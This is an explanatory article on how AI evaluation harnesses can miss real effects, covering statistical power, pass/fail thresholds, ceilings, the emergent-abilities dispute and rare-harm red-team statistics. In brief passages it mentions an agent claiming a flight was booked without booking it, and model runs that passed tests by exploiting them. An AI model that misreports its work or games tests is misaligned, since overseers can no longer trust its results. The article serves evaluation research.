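# How evaluation harnesses miss the effects of the interventions they test

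## What an evaluation harness is and how it can miss a real effect

An evaluation harness is the software that gives tasks to a language model, carries out the actions the model chooses, and turns the result into a score. AI developers and outside evaluators use harnesses to rank models, to judge whether a model is safe to release, and to test whether an intervention, such as a new training method, changes what a model does. To detect the effect of an intervention, the score has to change when the behaviour does. In some harnesses the score doesn't change with the behaviour being studied, so an experiment that uses one shows no effect whether or not the intervention worked.

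The word "harness" comes from software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that run a program under controlled conditions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the word into machine learning, where it first meant benchmark software and later also the machinery that lets a model act as an agent. *Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two: an agent harness manages the model's context, tools and execution, while an evaluation harness sets up tasks, records runs and verifies results. Because a score depends on both, "harness" here covers everything around the model: tasks, interface, scaffold and scorer. The scaffold wraps the model and may retry, filter, split up or submit work on its behalf. The scorer is the rule, program or judge model that turns what the model did into a number.

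### One task from prompt to score

The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, includes a small hacking exercise that shows how the parts of a harness work together. In each puzzle, the model has to find a secret string, called the flag, on a Linux machine. The harness starts an isolated copy of the machine, copies in the puzzle's files and sends the model its instructions. The model reasons and issues a command, the scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. The scaffold allows up to three attempts at submitting the correct flag and ends the run after thirty messages. The scorer then checks whether the submitted answer contains the correct flag. The harness logs the run and calculates the pass rate across all the puzzles.

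The pass rate leaves out much of how a model reached its answer. A model that finds the flag on its first submission gets the same score as one that stumbles on it on its third. If someone trains a model to check its answers before submitting, the pass rate alone might show no effect, because the scaffold already lets a model that doesn't check its answers retry after a wrong submission.

### What a null result can rule out

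An intervention is the change under test, such as a training method, a prompt, a steering vector (a fixed vector added to a model's internal activations) or, in trials with people, access to an AI assistant. The experimenter runs the same tasks with and without the intervention and compares the scores of the two arms. The result is a null if a statistical test detects no difference, and a false null if the intervention had a real effect anyway.

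How much a null result can rule out depends on the study's statistical power, which is the probability that its test detects an effect of a stated size, given that the effect reaches the score. The same calculation in reverse gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect the study would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. A null result counts against effects of that size or larger but leaves smaller ones open. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, "Insufficient resolution is not evidence that the systems are equal." In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged evaluators to calculate the minimum detectable effect beforehand, because evaluations are experiments and the literature on them had largely ignored what other sciences know about planning experiments.

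*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents in markets, found that prompting the agents to behave strategically made no significant difference to the market's error. How informative that null result is depends on the setting. In the "very hard" setting, the median error was 0.69 and the smallest change the study could reliably detect was 0.36, so the result is somewhat informative. In the "hard" setting, the median error was 0.28 and the smallest detectable change was 0.38, so the study could not have reliably detected the effect of even a prompt that eliminated the error.

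To claim that an effect is absent or too small to matter, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, with and without scaffolds, and set the margin at two percentage points either way. Two of the scaffolds each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points. With so many runs, that difference was statistically significant, but it also counted as equivalent under the two-point margin. A study can also find a non-significant difference without establishing equivalence.

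### Five links between an intervention and a result

All of this takes for granted that the effect reaches the score. For that to happen, and for the experimenter then to notice, five things have to go right:

1. The intervention reaches the model. One of Gringras's scaffolds, called map-reduce, splits a question up among several worker models, and the splitting step usually loses the multiple-choice options. Option markers appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to that step, but in at most five inputs at any worker position. A prompt change written into the options would hardly ever have arrived.
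2. The changed behaviour has a way to appear. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own benchmark of data-gathering tasks and found that its scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer by itself. Seven different models handed in byte-identical data. Training a model to cope better with failed requests would have had nothing to act on.
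3. The harness records the behaviour. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives the case of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked" when the database may or may not hold a reservation. A harness that keeps only the closing message loses the difference between an agent that books flights and one that merely announces them.
4. The scorer gives the changed behaviour a different number. In the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues audited, the scorer checked the form of a submission against the model's own account of it. A set of invented records scored 0.987, exactly what the correct records scored.
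5. The statistical test picks up the difference. The control studies in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) could detect only effects of about 17 to 23 percentage points or more, so a ten-point effect would most likely have passed unnoticed.

If one link fails, the harness misses the effect, however strong the other links are. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their scorer with one that compared submissions with the true records, but left the scaffold alone, every model still tied. Power analysis concerns only the last link. Evaluators' statistical advice dwells on that link, perhaps partly because it can be checked with a formula. The whole chain should deliver what psychometricians, who study how well tests and questionnaires measure people, call responsiveness, an instrument's ability to detect change in what it is meant to measure.

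### Too few runs, a coarse score, or a blind harness

A study with too few runs can produce a false null. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of drift in language models' stored memories, observed a difference of 0.009 between two arms with a sample of 172. The smallest difference it could have detected, its minimum detectable effect, was about 0.033. The sample a study needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference it is trying to detect, so settling whether 0.009 was real would have taken ten to fifteen times as much data. The paper leaves open whether the effect is absent or just small. If the budget allows, collecting more data solves the problem. In a worked example by Miller that Jarmak reports, drawing more responses per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%, with the same model and questions.

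A coarse or saturated score is a worse problem. The effect reaches the score but looks smaller than it is, because most of the changed behaviour falls within one scoring category or because the scores have piled up at the top or bottom of the scale. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 models on the prompts from five safety benchmarks and scored the responses to each set of prompts with all five benchmarks' scorers. The scorer from the benchmark ForbiddenQuestions marked 97.4% of responses to its own prompts as unsafe. On the same prompts, the other four scorers gave rates of about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The ceiling therefore came from the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which counts nearly anything that looks like an answer as unsafe. Suppose a training method halved the amount of usable harmful detail in a model's answers. The strictest scorer,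 which checks for such detail, could register the change, but the ForbiddenQuestions score would change only to the extent that the model stopped answering.

More runs still help in such a case, but the number needed grows quickly. If the scores reflect only a tenth of the effect, then by the same square rule the study needs about a hundred times as many runs, assuming the noise stays the same.

A harness can also be structurally blind to an effect, meaning that its score cannot depend on that effect. Zhang and colleagues state three conditions for avoiding this in an agent benchmark. The harness must leave to the model the decisions that the benchmark is meant to measure, the model's choices must vary, and at least some of those choices must lead to different scores. They built a version of their benchmark that left the model one decision, whether to retry a failed request or skip it. In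 120 episodes the models never chose to skip, so the score could not reflect any effect of that choice, and Zhang and colleagues note that a larger sample would not fix this.

The distinction between a coarse score and a blind one is not always sharp. A scorer that put every response in the same category would be blind, and one that puts 97.4% of them there is close to it. A bigger budget can make up for a coarse score, though wastefully, but it can't help if the score is blind. Near-identical scores are compatible with either problem, so usually the only way to tell which one a harness has is to look at how it works.

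### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model to ask about the user's purpose whenever a request could be innocent or harmful, such as how to get into a locked phone. The test set has 200 such requests. Before training, the model complies with 100 and refuses 100. After training, it complies with 40, refuses 40, and asks a clarifying question about the other 120, so by any ordinary standard the training has worked.

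The harness, however, accepts only "comply" or "refuse". If a reply is neither, the harness repeats the request until it gets one or the other. Nobody answers the model's question, so the model falls back on what it would have done before training. The compliance rate is therefore 50% in both arms. Using 20,000 requests would only narrow the confidence interval around a difference of zero. A power calculation would show that the sample was large enough to detect a small difference in scores, and an equivalence test would correctly find the scores equivalent, even though training changed how the model first responds.

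Other ways of fitting a question into two boxes give other results from the same behaviour:

| What the harness does with a clarifying question | Compliance before training | Compliance after training | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request until the model complies or refuses | 50% | 50% | No effect |
| Discards the reply | 50% (100 of 200) | 50% (40 of 80) | No effect |
| Counts it as compliance | 50% | 80% | The model became less careful |
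| Counts it as refusal | 50% | 20% | The model became more cautious |
| Has a third category for questions | 50%, with no questions | 20%, with questions in 60% of cases | The model learned to ask |

The null result from discarding replies is partly luck, because it depends on the questions having replaced equal numbers of compliances and refusals. A careful analyst would also ask why 120 replies were missing. The null result from repeating the request leaves no such sign of a problem in the scores.

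These rules are ordinary. In one of the Inspect tutorial's examples, a maths test, the scorer looks for an answer line in a set form and marks a reply without one as incorrect, with the note "No answer". In another, a geography question, the model can ask for a hint only because the programmer wrote a routine that recognises the request and supplies one. The developer in the invented case would need both a third category and a similar routine to simulate a user who answers, in order to learn whether asking leads to better outcomes.

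### What false nulls cost, and the opposite error

In safety research, a false null can cause people to drop a method that works. The developer above would probably have abandoned the training. Anthropic describes a milder case from ordinary product testing. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its one-shot coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo built new tests and saw the improvement. It had reason to keep looking because the new model was supposed to be better. A researcher who gets a null result from an untried safety technique has much less reason to suspect the harness.

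A harness that misses a real effect can also lead evaluators to declare a real hazard absent. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed institutes, warns that evaluators may underestimate a model's abilities if they don't work to draw them out. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold. One of the faults was a scorer that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". If the benchmark had tested for a dangerous skill, the first score would have made the model look much safer than it was. The guide also observes that automating scoring pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, which suggests that harnesses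 will most often miss real effects on behaviour that is hard to score automatically.

Faults in a harness can also create false effects. Gringras found that using a keyword-based rule to spot refusals, instead of the judge model he used, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Chance can also create false effects when there are few runs. One configuration of Jarmak's coding agent led another by 0.054, mostly because of a single task. After three repeats of everything, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task disappeared.

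*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a harness that graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. The benchmark's scoring function worked out the right answer by writing the reference solution into the database the agent had been using, and it never restored the earlier contents. Chen's harness read the database again after the session ended, so it found the reference solution there. The measured success rate over 4,320 episodes was 94.3%, and the corrected rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 points and changed which agent ranked first. A fault like this can produce a false ranking, and it can also hide a real improvement by pushing every agent's score close to the maximum.

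## Why thresholds, ceilings and missing options hide effects

An experimenter can work out what a coarse score will cost before running anything. The main tool is a standard planning formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of an experiment needs about

7.85 × (variance of one score in arm A + variance of one score in arm B) ÷ (difference between the averages)²

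runs. Variance measures how much the scores scatter from run to run, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. A scoring rule changes both the difference and the scatter, so the cost of a rule depends on what it does to the ratio between them.

### Cutting a graded quality into pass and fail

Suppose the quality of a model's work varies between runs, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and an intervention shifts the distribution up by a small amount δ. If the scorer measures quality directly, the mean scores of the two arms differ by δ, and the variance within each arm is 1.

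A pass/fail scorer reports only whether the quality exceeds a threshold. The shift carries over the threshold the runs that used to fall just short of it, which are a fraction δ × φ(z) of all runs. Here z is the distance from the average to the threshold, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The variance of a pass/fail score is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Squaring each difference, dividing it by its variance and comparing the two results gives the efficiency of pass/fail scoring, the share of the graded score's information that it keeps:

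efficiency = φ(z)² ÷ (p(1 − p))

At a pass rate of 50%, the threshold sits on the average, φ(0) is 0.399, and the efficiency is 0.159 ÷ 0.25, or 0.64. It falls quickly as the threshold moves away from the average:

| Pass rate | φ(z) | Efficiency | Runs needed, as a multiple of the graded score's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 16% | 0.242 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 0.103 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
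| 1% | 0.027 | 0.07 | 14 |

The curve is symmetric, so a pass rate of 99% is as wasteful as one of 1%.

The formula is exact only for very small shifts, but it is a good approximation for larger ones. Medical researchers face the same choice when they divide patients into "responders" and "non-responders". *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (Snapinn and Jiang, 2007) gives the sample sizes under the same bell-curve model. To detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations with 90% power, a trial needs 526 patients per group if it compares averages. If it compares response rates, it needs 827 with the threshold midway between the groups, and 4,053 with the threshold two standard deviations out, where about 2% of patients respond. These are 1.6 and 7.7 times the 526 needed to compare averages, and the formula gives 1.6 and 7.6.

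Snapinn and Jiang trace the loss to lumping unlike outcomes together. With a cut-off at 5% weight loss, a patient who loses 5.1% counts the same as one who loses 20%, and one who loses 4.9% counts the same as one who gains 10%. A few grades are enough to keep most of the information. On the same bell curve, three equally common grades keep 79% of it, and five keep 89%.

Some benchmarks measure how well an agent did but report only whether it passed. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, an agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new query's runtime, compares it with a limit and reports only pass or fail. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found unreported measurements like this in 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. They reran 13 of the 18, changing the tests only to print the measurement.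 Three of the four models tied on pass/fail, but on a portfolio-optimisation task that all three always passed, Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold and the other two models' was 1.3-fold. An intervention that raised the speedup from 1.3-fold to 10.9-fold would not have changed that task's score.

The table suggests that efficiency is high only for models whose typical work lies near the bar. Raising the bar, the usual remedy for a test that has become too easy, would therefore move the problem from stronger models to weaker ones. Dong and colleagues tested this remedy on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests with numerical scores. With the bar at the median human's score, the ten best models released after 2025 were statistically indistinguishable. With the bar at the contest winner's score, they separated into two groups, but 89% of the models released earlier scored zero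 on every task. Using six bars per task separated the newer top ten into three groups and left no model at zero, though the third group is uncertain because there were only 40 tasks.

### Ten steps that must all succeed

Many agent tasks are chains of steps, and the scorer gives credit only if every step succeeds. If a task has ten independent steps and an intervention raises the model's success rate at each step from 0.6 to 0.7, the chance of completing all ten rises from 0.6% (0.6¹⁰) to 2.8% (0.7¹⁰). The score rises by only 2.2 percentage points, despite a large improvement at every step.

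The planning formula gives 7.85 × (0.0060 + 0.0274) ÷ 0.0222², or about 530 runs per arm, to detect that change. If the harness scores all ten steps in every run, the difference to detect is 0.1 and the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.1², or about 353 steps per arm, which is 36 runs. All-or-nothing scoring therefore needs roughly fifteen times as many runs.

That comparison assumes the run continues after a failed step. If it stops at the first failure, as it must when each step depends on the one before, runs average only 2.5 attempted steps in one arm and 3.2 in the other. Scoring the steps still helps, but the study then needs about 130 runs per arm.

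The penalty for all-or-nothing scoring also depends on how good the model already is, and it becomes a problem when complete success is rare. If the intervention raises per-step success from 0.90 to 0.95, the pass rate rises from 35% to 60%. All-or-nothing scoring then needs 59 runs per arm and step-by-step scoring needs 44, a difference that hardly matters.

Steps within a run are rarely fully independent, since a model that misreads the task tends to fail at several of them. If steps in the same run have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction multiplies the 36 runs by 1.9, to about 68. When errors cluster in some runs, they also leave more of the other runs without errors, which raises both pass rates. The advantage of scoring steps is therefore smaller than fifteen to one.

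Pass/fail scores in agent benchmarks hide a lot of partial success. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of tests of research work, scores each run 1 or 0 but also records how many test cases it passed. Runs that scored 0 still passed between 52% and 66% of their test cases on average, depending on the agent. The average was near the top of that range for the strongest agents and near the bottom for the weakest. If an intervention raised a weak agent's failed runs to the level of a strong agent's failed runs, they would all still score 0.

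### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic was behind a dispute about how language models improve with size. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which large models had and smaller ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, accuracy stayed close to zero through several model sizes and then rose sharply.

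In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule had produced many of the sudden jumps in ability reported in larger models. If a model gets each token (a word or part of one) right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability of about p to the power L. As p grows steadily, a score that counts only fully correct answers therefore stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then rises sharply. They conceded that tokens aren't independent, but found that the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves.

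"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems. Exact-match accuracy jumped sharply as the models got larger. Scoring the same answers by edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, showed a smooth improvement instead. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. A test that is too short can hide a low success rate completely. At a true pass rate of 0.6%, for example, a test of 100 questions will show no passes more than half the time.

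Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Two of its 39 preferred metrics, both all-or-nothing, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on it. They wrote that some previously claimed cases "appear to be mirages", but did not conclude that emergence never happens.

Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and plotted their test results against pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four benchmarks, including the exam questions of MMLU, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. They also tried continuous metrics on two of the four, including the probability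 the model gave to the correct answer, and the turning point remained. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that modular arithmetic and some translation tasks still jump under other metrics. It also questions the cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used in their BIG-Bench count, under which scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have counted as emergent.

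A continuous metric can also be hard to interpret. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that a multiple-choice score depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong options listed as well as to the right one. A model can give the right answer more probability than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen more.

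In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) partly disagree with both camps. They trained hundreds of small models, with those of each size differing only in their random starting point. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned the skill and models that hadn't, and the clusters remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. The share of models that succeeded changed gradually with size, though performance could jump within any single series of models. They found the same two clusters on MMLU when they reset the last layers of a small language model 80 times and retrained it each time.

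Suppose a training intervention raises the share of runs that acquire a skill from 30% to 60%. If an experimenter trains one model per arm, both models or neither will have the skill 46% of the time, and only the untreated model will have it 12% of the time. Finer scoring or more test questions wouldn't help, because each arm would still have only one observation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. That seems right, but experimenters can still apply the lesson of 2023 that a pass rate that stays at zero is weak evidence that the model's underlying performance hasn't changed.

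### Questions that nearly every model passes

Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, describes how much each question in a test can reveal about a test-taker. In its common two-parameter form, the probability P of passing an item depends on the test-taker's ability θ, the item's difficulty b, and its discrimination a, which is how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

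The information an item gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the test-taker passes and a is the item's discrimination. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that this is greatest when ability equals difficulty. The test-taker then passes half the time, and the information is a²/4. For an item that a model passes 98% of the time, P(1 − P) is 0.0196 instead of 0.25, so the item gives about a thirteenth of the information. An item that a model passes 2% of the time gives equally little, so floors hide effects as much as ceilings do.

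The same gain in ability takes a larger sample to detect when the model already passes most items. If an intervention raises ability by 0.2 on items with a discrimination of 1, a pass rate of 50% rises to 55%, and a study needs about 1,570 answers per arm to detect the change. A pass rate of 98.0% rises to only 98.4%, and the study needs about 22,000 answers per arm.

A ceiling also limits how large a measured effect can be. On a 200-question benchmark, a model that scores 98% gets four questions wrong. If an intervention removed all four errors, Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, would give a p-value of 0.12, and a test that pairs the answers by question would give almost the same. With one answer per question, the benchmark therefore cannot show a significant improvement for this model, even from a perfect intervention.

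Hofmann and colleagues deal with the problem by choosing questions to suit the model. Their method estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative remaining question. In a simulated training run, the most informative questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, shifted from very easy at the start to very difficult at the end. On MMLU, their method gave less noisy results than random sampling and predicted results on a related benchmark better, with a fiftieth of the questions.

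Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same model to six safety benchmarks. On one, the Anthropic Red Team set, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present this spread as extra resolution at the ceiling.

Part of that spread arises because item response theory stretches the ends of the pass-rate scale, which magnifies the uncertainty along with the differences. The benchmark has 1,000 items, so a score of 0.999 means one unsafe response and a score of 0.957 means 43, a difference that was already clear in the raw scores. One unsafe response versus two is very little evidence that two models differ, however far apart their estimates are. Item response theory does help by giving more weight to items that discriminate well, but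 its rankings were nearly identical to those from raw scores, with a correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. Reanalysis can make better use of the few informative answers, but getting more of them requires harder items.

### When nothing harmful happens

Safety test results are often at the extreme of the scale, with no harmful outputs. If a model produces harmful outputs at a rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, 300 runs will produce no harmful outputs 4.9% of the time. So seeing none in 300 runs rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

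When n trials produce no events, medical statisticians use the rule of three to put the upper limit on the event rate at about 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 discussion with the underlying point that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, showing that a rate is below 10%, 1% or 0.1% requires 29, 299 or 2,995 trials, respectively, without an event.

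Detecting a difference between two arms takes more trials than bounding the harm rate in one. Suppose a safety method halves the rate of a harm from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and the experimenter runs 300 trials per arm. Both arms will record no harm 64% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that bounding a model's harm rate below 1% takes 299 prompts with no harm, while detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per arm.

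Kaur's main result is a theorem about when a clean result is worth having. It compares two hypotheses: that the harm rate is p, which is too high, and that it is some fraction r of p, which is acceptable. The likelihood ratio, which is how probable the clean result is under the first hypothesis compared with the second, is

Λ = ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp))ⁿ

A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ. With 300 runs, p at 1% and r at one half, Λ is 0.22, so the odds fall by a factor of 4.5. With p at 0.1%, Λ is 0.86 and the odds barely change. Kaur then fixes the largest number of runs an evaluator can do, N, and the smallest worthwhile change in the odds, τ. Clean runs can change the odds that much within this limit only if p is above roughly −ln τ ÷ (N(1 − r)). If N is 100,000 and the odds need only be halved, the boundary is about one harmful output in 72,000.

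Recalculation confirms the formulas, and the boundary doesn't depend much on which rate counts as acceptable. If the acceptable rate were zero instead of half of p, the boundary would only halve. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and says the contribution is applying it to evaluation design.

Kaur reports that with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. This is less surprising than it sounds, because at those numbers both results count in the model's favour. An unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs on average and an acceptable one between two and three, so even a single harmful output suggests that the model is acceptable.

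The assumption that trials are independent matters more. Test writers often produce prompts by varying a small number of templates, and a model that refuses one variant is likely to refuse the others. Suppose the 300 prompts are 12 templates with 25 variants each. If the model always treats all variants of a template alike, the test has made only 12 independent observations, and a clean result rules out only rates above 22%. With a milder correlation of 0.1 within templates, the limit is about 2%, twice what the independent calculation gives. (This last calculation treats each template's harm rate as a draw from a beta distribution, which Kaur recommends over simply shrinking the sample size.) Kaur also counts an expert's whole attack campaign as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the answers to earlier ones.

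The theorem also concerns counting harmful outputs, which is pass/fail scoring with a very distant threshold. Suppose harmfulness followed a bell curve and one output in 100,000 crossed the threshold. The efficiency formula then gives 0.0002, so a graded harm score would carry about 5,000 times as much information about a shift in the average. Graded scoring could therefore show that a safety method had an effect in cases where counting would take too many outputs to be practical. It could not establish the rate of rare disasters, because nobody knows whether the bell curve holds that far out, and a method can make ordinary outputs milder without changing the worst ones.

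Kaur's formula also accounts for better testing methods. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With a fixed set of prompts that has a harm rate of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean results. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so repeating the campaign can't help tell them apart.

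### Behaviours that have no place in the score

If a harness lacks a channel through which a behaviour could affect the score, the average score won't show a change in how often the model behaves that way. The average score in one arm of an experiment is the sum, over all the ways the model might behave, of each behaviour's probability times its average score. An intervention changes the probabilities, but if every behaviour that becomes more or less likely earns the same average score, the changes cancel. Suppose an intervention raises the share of runs in which a model double-checks its sources from 20% to 80%, and the average score is 0.7 with or without the check. The overall average is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.7 before the intervention and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.7 after it.

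The expected difference between the two arms is zero, so the sample-size formula divides by zero and no sample is large enough. If each behaviour also produces the same distribution of scores, a significance test will report a difference 5% of the time, its false-alarm rate, however many runs the study has.

A power calculation assumes that the effect reaches the score, so the calculated power can be high even when the harness cannot detect the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a simulated power of 0.998 with 20 runs per arm for an experiment whose scorer discarded duplicate records before counting, so the planned injection of duplicates could not affect the result.

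The remedy for a missing channel depends on where the information was lost. Kaur cites the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing a record cannot add information about what produced it. If the full transcripts survive and only the scorer missed the behaviour, the experimenter can write a better scorer and apply it to the old runs. If the harness never recorded the behaviour, or never gave the model an opportunity for it, the experimenter has to change the harness and run the experiment again. Dong and colleagues had to do new runs of Terminal-Bench because the published logs contained the quantity they were measuring for only four tasks, and those logs came from machines of different speeds.

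When a trial reports no side effects, medical reviewers also ask whether its methods could have detected them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such reviews, recommends the rule of three, but it lists the thoroughness of the methods for detecting harm ahead of the number of patients. The rule assumes that the trial would have recorded a side effect if one had occurred.

### The case for pass/fail

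Pass/fail is still sometimes the right score, because the threshold is what people care about. Snapinn and Jiang generally advise against responder analyses, but they make an exception when a cut-off decides something, such as whether a patient goes into hospital or has surgery. In those cases they consider the response rate highly relevant "despite any cost in power". The same is true of many agent tasks. For example, a payment that reaches the wrong account is no use to the customer, no matter how many of the earlier steps the agent got right.

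Partial credit can also reward progress that never finishes the task. Suppose the model can't do the last step of the ten-step task. An intervention that raises the success rate on each of the other nine steps from 0.6 to 0.7 lifts the average from 5.4 completed steps to 6.3, and the model still finishes no tasks. This is a real effect for someone studying whether a training method improves the model's work, but it would be of little use to someone deciding whether to deploy the agent.

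Pass/fail scoring can also catch changes that an average misses. Snapinn and Jiang describe a treatment that helps some patients and harms others, so that the average stays the same while outcomes spread out. If an intervention doubled the standard deviation of the quality of a model's work without changing the average, a comparison of averages would show no effect, but the pass rate at a threshold originally one standard deviation above the average would rise from 16% to 31%.

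Graded scores have measurement problems of their own, so a finer score is not necessarily a more responsive one. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) notes that direct judgements of an agent's individual steps can be sensitive to how the labels are defined and to the judge's biases. Dong and colleagues found that on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, their graded score separated the best models less well than pass/fail did, because a few extreme results dominated it. On SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speedups, the official continuous score separated the models worst of all the scoring rules they tried. That score used a harmonic mean, which lets failed tasks dominate the result.

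Several proposals keep the threshold and recover some of the lost information. Snapinn and Jiang suggest using the most powerful measure, usually the continuous one, to establish that an effect exists, and then judging separately whether it is large enough to matter, partly from response rates at several cut-offs. *Analysis of responder-based endpoints* (Wason, McMenamin and Dodd, 2020) describes a method that estimates the proportion of responders more precisely by using the measurements behind the classification, a gain equivalent to enlarging the sample by more than 30%. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, reports both the share of tasks in which every check passed and a weighted average of the checks, so readers can tell a near miss from an early breakdown.

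Dong and colleagues propose giving zero to any run that fails a pass/fail gate and a graded score to any run that passes. The graded score is log(J ÷ J_base) ÷ log(J_ref ÷ J_base), limited to between 0 and 3, where J is the measured quantity, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is an expert's result. If the expert made a program four times as fast as the baseline, an agent scores 0.5 for making it twice as fast, 1 for matching the expert and 1.5 for making it eight times as fast. The gate has to be hard to cheat, because a graded score gives an agent more to gain by cheating. In their rerun, two runs by one model passed the unchanged tests by exploiting them. Both stood out in the printed measurements, which the original pass/fail score would have discarded.

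## How psychometrics tests whether an instrument responds to change

An experimenter can test whether a score responds to change. Most of the methods come from medicine, where researchers often have to measure pain, fatigue or low mood with questionnaires. If a questionnaire doesn't detect improvement, an effective treatment will look useless, so psychometricians have developed ways to check for this problem.

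### Ranking people and registering change

*A methodological framework for assessing health indices* (Kirshner and Guyatt, 1985) distinguished three purposes an instrument can serve. Researchers use a discriminative instrument to tell people apart at one point in time, a predictive one to forecast a person's outcome or another test's result, and an evaluative one to measure change. Kirshner and Guyatt argued that these purposes often have conflicting requirements, starting with which questions to include.

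In *Measuring Health-related Quality of Life*, Guyatt, Feeny and Patrick (1993) write, for example, that a questionnaire for telling people with thyroid disease from people without it should probably leave out fatigue, which is too common among people without the disease. They would include fatigue if the questionnaire were meant to find out whether treatment helps, because it matters so much in patients' daily lives.

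Guyatt, Kirshner and Jaeschke (1992), in *Measuring health status*, point out that both kinds of instrument need a strong signal relative to the noise. For ranking, the signal is the spread between people, and its strength relative to the noise is usually measured by reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between subjects. The signal for evaluation is instead the change within people.

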